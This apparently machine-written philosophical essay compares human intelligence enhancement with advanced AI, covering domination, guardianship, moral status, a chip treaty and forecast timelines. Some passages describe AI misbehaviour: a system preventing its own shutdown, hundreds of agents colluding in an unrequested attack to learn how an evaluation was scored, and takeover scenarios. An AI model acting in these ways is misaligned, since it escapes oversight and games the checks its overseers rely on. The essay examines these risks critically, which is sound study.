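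The line between humans and AI systems already exists, and the gap in power could be far wider than between enhanced and unenhanced humans. An AI system would not have to despise people to dominate them. If they might interfere, taking control away from them would help it reach almost any goal, whether or not it feels anything. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, makes a related point about human tyrants, who would find it cheaper and quicker to build drones than to breed and educate soldiers who fall ill and may rebel. So domination requires only power, which might belong to an AI system or to whoever controls it.

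The fear of a first strike also applies to AI, because people can shut a system down, and a system that expects this has a reason to prevent it. Whether the system is conscious matters only for judging what people do to it. Killing enhanced children to avert a future war would be an atrocity, but switching off a dangerous machine wrongs nobody unless the machine is conscious.

### Competence and civil liberties

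The philosopher Daniel Wikler described a less violent threat in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Courts appoint guardians for some adults with severe intellectual disabilities, and most people accept this as being for those adults' own good. Wikler asked what would stop an enhanced majority from treating the rest of us in the same way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

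1. A society may restrict the liberties of people who are not competent to manage their own affairs, for their own good.
2. How much competence a person needs depends on how difficult her society has made ordinary life.
3. A much smarter majority would gain from making ordinary life more difficult.
4. People with normal present-day abilities would then no longer be competent to manage their affairs.
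5. Therefore the majority could justly restrict their liberties.

The natural reply is that competence is a threshold, not a ranking. Being better at arithmetic doesn't entitle a professor to take over a plumber's bank account. Premise 2 is meant to answer this reply by showing that the majority can raise the threshold. If nearly everyone could absorb a 400-page mortgage contract in a minute, banks would write such contracts, and a person of ordinary intelligence would fall below the new threshold and might sign away her house.

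Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. Most people today don't understand the whole tax code, but they hire accountants rather than lose the right to spend their money. A classical liberal can accept guardians for people who cannot form or follow their own plans, while denying that cleverer people may overrule those who can. Guardianship might also fall on the people least willing to accept it. Bognar imagines a decent democracy that offers everyone safe enhancements. Many citizens refuse them because they distrust the government and its experts, much as some people refused COVID-19 vaccines. If an enhanced majority then put the refusers under guardianship, it would confirm their suspicions.

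The argument applies to AI without any assumption about consciousness, because a system can manage a pension well without experiencing anything. AI agents could also raise the threshold for competence by drafting contracts and regulations that no unaided person could follow. But AI can lower the threshold too, because a chatbot can explain a mortgage to anyone who asks, whereas other people can't draw on an enhanced neighbour's intelligence in the same way. Most people could then remain competent, but they would depend on the AI's help.

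The argument that greater competence justifies authority fails for AI. A guardian has to act for the ward's benefit, and a court that is at least as capable as the guardian can dismiss one who steals. If a superintelligent system managed everybody's affairs, its competence would make it more useful as long as it was loyal, but no court could follow its reasoning well enough to dismiss it if it wasn't.

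### Beings that might count for more

Being able to overpower people is different from having interests that matter more than theirs, and Allen Buchanan doubts that any enhancement could make someone's interests matter more. He treats personhood as a threshold that a being passes if it can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable itself. Everyone who passes has the same moral status, so making someone better at reasoning would not raise theirs. Buchanan adds that nobody has managed to describe a higher threshold.

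Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, thinks such beings, which he calls post-persons, are possible. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong thresholds, above which no improvement makes any difference, and weak ones, above which only a large improvement does. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into beginners', intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class may differ quite a lot, but one who improved enough would move up. If personhood works like this, all human beings can have equal moral status and other beings can still have a higher one.

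Buchanan also regards persons as inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher moral status. Agar answers with an argument from Jeff McMahan, who holds that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town from the plant's reactor. If the workers were post-persons, it might be wrong to sacrifice them even to save the town.

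Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe the higher threshold. If the qualification is a form of reasoning, then anyone who fully understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. He compares this with understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which requires being able to work through the main steps of the proof. This explains why we might fail to describe a higher status even if it exists, but we would also fail if none existed. Agar therefore needs a separate reason to believe in it. He points out that people already sacrifice rocks before animals and animals before persons, so it would be surprising if the series ended with us. This is weak evidence, because humans drew up the series.

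Agar does not welcome post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over ours. He argues that we have no duty to create them, so we can avoid creating those needs. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, agrees that Buchanan's response to the objection fails, but he outlines another. A defender of enhancement might say, for instance, that losing the highest moral status need not make anyone worse off. A patient who is tenth in a fast queue may see a doctor sooner than one who is first in a queue that hardly moves, and post-persons might be very good at curing people.

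Unlike the argument about domination, this one depends on whether AI systems have interests. A system without interests has no needs to put before ours, even if it is better than everyone at everything. If a system did have the higher moral status, Agar's reason for not creating it would be stronger than in the human case. Enhanced children are born one at a time, but a company could make a million copies of such a system in an afternoon, and each copy's claims would take priority over human claims.

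Agar's argument for deference is much weaker when applied to AI. He thinks we should trust sincere, cognitively superior beings about moral status, just as he trusts mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1 even though it still seems absurd to him. But it is hard to tell whether an AI is sincere. Developers can train a model to say that it deserves priority over human beings, or to deny it, so neither statement is much evidence. Mathematicians and computer programs could check Claude's proof about invariant subspaces step by step, but nobody has a way to check a claim to moral priority, especially one that would benefit the claimant.

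### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty to avoid superintelligence. It would move the most advanced chips into data centres that international inspectors can monitor, and ban research into more capable AI. To be safe, they would let nobody keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. The ban might not hold forever, since researchers could find ways to do more with fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore use the time to make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that these people could solve the problems that nobody has solved so far. This is almost the reverse of the treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted, which would forbid the most promising way of making such people.

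*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives several further reasons to think that amplifying human intelligence would make AI less dangerous. Good outcomes take more knowledge to bring about than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open, but helping her requires knowing where to cut and what to do next, and a nuclear reactor is easier to melt down than to run. And if the first misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody can learn to build a safe one by trial and error, so people have to understand the problem in advance. More intelligence should help most with problems that have to be solved this way.

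Amplification might also change what people want to build. If millions of new geniuses were curing diseases, companies could no longer say that only AI would cure them. Smarter AI researchers might notice the danger sooner, just as people who understand exponential growth are alarmed by the first thousand cases of an epidemic. Researchers who now dismiss critics as ignorant of AI would find that harder to do if the critics were clearly smarter and better informed than they were.

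In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the same author looks for reasons to think the opposite and concedes that some are serious. The essay divides AI research into "Red" work, large training runs based on proven ideas, and "Blue" work, the search for new ideas. Red work needs money, chips and electricity as well as intelligence, and inspectors can find a large data centre. Blue work depends mainly on hard thinking, and someone can do it at home on an ordinary computer. Very intelligent people would therefore speed up Blue work the most, and a treaty about chips would do little to stop them. Regulation would speed up less, because it takes persuasion, negotiation and time for people to change their minds, and most of the people who need persuading would be too old to benefit from embryo-based enhancement.

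Alignment research may also benefit little from extra intelligence. Capabilities researchers can try many ideas in parallel, see immediately which work, and combine the successful ones. According to the essay, an advance in alignment is often a new understanding of why some approach cannot work, and each researcher has to absorb the earlier lessons before making progress. Adding many moderately clever people would then help capabilities research more than alignment.

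A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that at the present speed alignment needs *A* years of work and superintelligence needs *C*, and that enhanced people multiply the two speeds by *a* and *c*. Alignment comes first only if

*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*, which means *a*/*c* > *A*/*C*

If solving alignment would take 40 years and building superintelligence 30, doubling the speed of both cuts these to 20 and 15 years, so superintelligence still arrives before alignment is solved. If enhanced people triple the speed of alignment research but only double the speed of capabilities research, alignment takes about 13 years and is solved first. The general benefits of intelligence are therefore not enough to show that enhancement would reduce the danger. Enhancement helps if it speeds up safety work by a larger factor than capabilities work, or if enhanced people decide not to build superintelligence.

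One reader of part 2 finds discouraging evidence on the second possibility. If about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are working to reduce the danger from AI, then intelligence does not seem to bring much strategic good sense. Another reader objected that this figure assumes the average IQ worldwide is the same as in rich countries, but a corrected estimate was still several million. Most people, whatever their ability, work on what their jobs reward, so the evidence may reflect salaries more than judgement. But enhanced people would have the same financial incentives, and AI companies would be keen to recruit them.

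### What enhanced people would keep

The case for preferring smarter people also needs a premise that its supporters seldom state in full. It can be put like this:

1. Humanity needs more intelligence than it now has, in order to make superintelligence safe or to manage without it.
2. Enhanced people would keep the motives, bonds and vulnerability that make human beings mostly safe to live with.
3. An AI system of the same intelligence might have none of these.
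4. Therefore humanity should look for the extra intelligence in people and not in machines.

Premise 2 seems reasonable for modest enhancement. In the two posts, "amplification" means raising people's ability to solve problems, perhaps by 30 or 50 IQ points, without changing their kindness or emotional stability. People with very high IQs already exist, and they love their children and fear death like everyone else.

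Shared values are less certain to survive larger changes. Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for human beings but might have no value for radically enhanced ones. A woman who thought a thousand times faster than her husband might find a conversation with him as slow as watching a plant grow. She could lose interest in what he cares about without becoming cruel. Part 2 adds that society knows how to bring up, persuade and punish people of roughly ordinary abilities. It might be worse at teaching values to children far outside that range, and at noticing when they lied. The essay compares amplification that increases capability without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without the self-control.

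This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. The harder alignment is, the more intelligent the people who solve it must be, and the less we can assume that they will still think and feel as we do.

Premise 3 also needs qualifying, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have written about love, promises and fairness. Developers can also retrain a model that behaves badly. It would be wrong to do the same to a child, so a society that raised a cruel genius could only argue with him or lock him up.

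But a system can understand human values without having them, just as a con artist can understand a victim's values without sharing them. METR's August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face found that hundreds of AI agents had cooperated in an attack nobody asked for, apparently to find out how an evaluation was scored. This is weak evidence about what the agents valued, if they valued anything, but it shows that learning from human writing had not made them reliably restrained. Being able to correct a model also helps only if someone notices the fault while the model is still under control.

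The strongest support for premise 2, that enhanced humans are safer, comes from their physical vulnerability rather than their values. Enhanced people would need food and air, so a poisoned atmosphere would kill them too. They would sleep, grow old and take years to raise children, and nobody could copy them. If the first thousand turned out badly, there would be only a thousand of them, whereas a fault in a popular model may be present in every copy. An enhanced person could still do terrible harm by designing a disease, as the argument about misuse showed.

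### AI systems as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea that machines would replace us. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken its place, and he thought a person who became a machine could survive as a pattern of information. The economist Robin Hanson defends a less enthusiastic version of this view in his blog post *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023). He thinks people would have many of the same fears about the distant future even without AI. Our human descendants will probably be more capable than we are, hold values we would find strange, and run the world without consulting us. We don't usually think this would justify controlling them. If AI systems are also our descendants, made by us and shaped by our culture, Hanson thinks they deserve similar tolerance.

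This argument has some merit. A medieval monk might have been appalled by a modern city, but few people who live in one would conclude that he should have prevented it. Someone who objects to AI systems merely because they are made of silicon, or because they won't share her taste in music, has a weak case.

The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* challenges the assumption that something of us would remain if "we" lived on as software. It suggests that a robotic successor might have no more in common with us than we have with our lemur-like ancestor, who could not have imagined a good human life. Such a future may look attractive only because we describe it in human terms. This is a good reason to distrust Moravec's optimism, but if we cannot understand that future, we are also poorly placed to say that it would be worse than ours.

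Consciousness matters more here than anywhere else in the comparison. A reader of *New cause area* points out that enhanced humans would certainly be conscious, while unconscious machines might leave a "dead universe" in which nothing could experience anything of value. If an unconscious system inherited the Earth and no conscious beings remained, tolerating its values would benefit no one, whereas parents who leave a house to a child with odd tastes still benefit the child.

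Carlsmith discusses Hanson's view in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), the essay series that includes *On Green*. He agrees that fear of AI can turn into hostility to whatever is different, and he takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will deserve gentleness. But gentleness, even if it is admirable, does not make the other party safe. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and treated them as friends, until a bear killed and ate him.

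Carlsmith also separates having strange values from killing people or taking what belongs to them. Liberal societies tolerate a man who cares only about collecting paperclips if he does it in his own garage, but not if he melts down his neighbours' cars. People who fear an AI takeover fear killing and theft, which we would also condemn in our grandchildren. So Hanson's comparison supports tolerating AI systems that respect other people's lives and property, but gives no reason to accept a violent takeover. If AI systems have interests, people who expect them to respect such boundaries may have to respect some in return.

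Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* gives less support to those who prefer enhanced humans. People who fear AI often argue that a small error in a system's values would become disastrous once the system had enormous power. Carlsmith observes that humans' values differ too, and might differ more after long reflection. If small differences are enough for disaster, then a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous to everyone else. If they are not, slightly imperfect AI is less frightening. Either way, it seems wise to prevent any one agent from getting so much power. That is easier with many enhanced people who need one another than with a million copies of one model.

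### Twenty years to grow up

All of this assumes that enhanced people would arrive in time. *New cause area* favours reprogenetics, which lets parents choose some of their future children's genes. In a comment on part 2, its author guesses that researchers with $200 million to $1 billion might produce a large increase in intelligence this way within five to ten years. The children would then need 15 to 20 years before they could contribute. Even if someone supplied the money in 2027, the first of them would start work between about 2047 and 2057.

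Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are even roughly right, the decisions about AI will be made before the first enhanced children are born.

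*FAQ*, an essay by the same author on whether AI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help, responds to this problem. It concedes that the method is almost useless if artificial general intelligence arrives within 15 years, but argues that no one should be more than about 80% confident that it will. One reason it gives is that current models get most of their abilities from copying what people have already written, and remain poor at producing new concepts. This has become less convincing since AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Another reason is that AI mostly speeds up coding, which is not what holds back the most important research. METR's findings at Anthropic make this less convincing too.

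The essay's other reply is that even a small chance of a slow future can make the work worthwhile. Suppose that enhanced people would end the danger 50 years from now, and that extra effort today would bring this forward to 40. If AI that kills everyone has a constant chance *h* of arriving in each year until then, the extra effort reduces the risk of extinction by

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

The first two rows below use the essay's own figures, and the third uses a rate closer to current forecasts.

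| Chance of arrival each year | Even odds of arrival within | Reduction in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1 percentage point |
| 30% | 2 years | Less than one in a million |

The last row seems to defeat the case for the extra effort, but nobody should be certain which row is right. If there is a one-in-five chance that a treaty or an unexpected technical obstacle will reduce the yearly risk to 5%, the extra effort is still worth about one percentage point. Nearly all of this value comes from futures in which something else has already slowed AI down.

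Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and *FAQ* favors switching to it if a government funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, it may not be any faster. Geneticists can learn which genes matter from the enormous number of people already alive, but an experiment on an adult brain may take a year to produce one result. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and no known method is likely to produce a large gain.

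The reader who warned of a dead universe would reverse the order, making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement quickly. That would solve the problem of timing, but it assumes that AI safety, the problem enhanced people were supposed to solve, has already been solved. Announcing a serious amplification programme might even make matters worse, because, as part 2 warns, AI companies could hurry to finish before the enhanced generation was old enough to stop them. Amplification therefore gives people a way to use a pause in AI development but cannot replace one. The pause would have to last at least twenty years, whereas Anthropic has announced a delay of six weeks.
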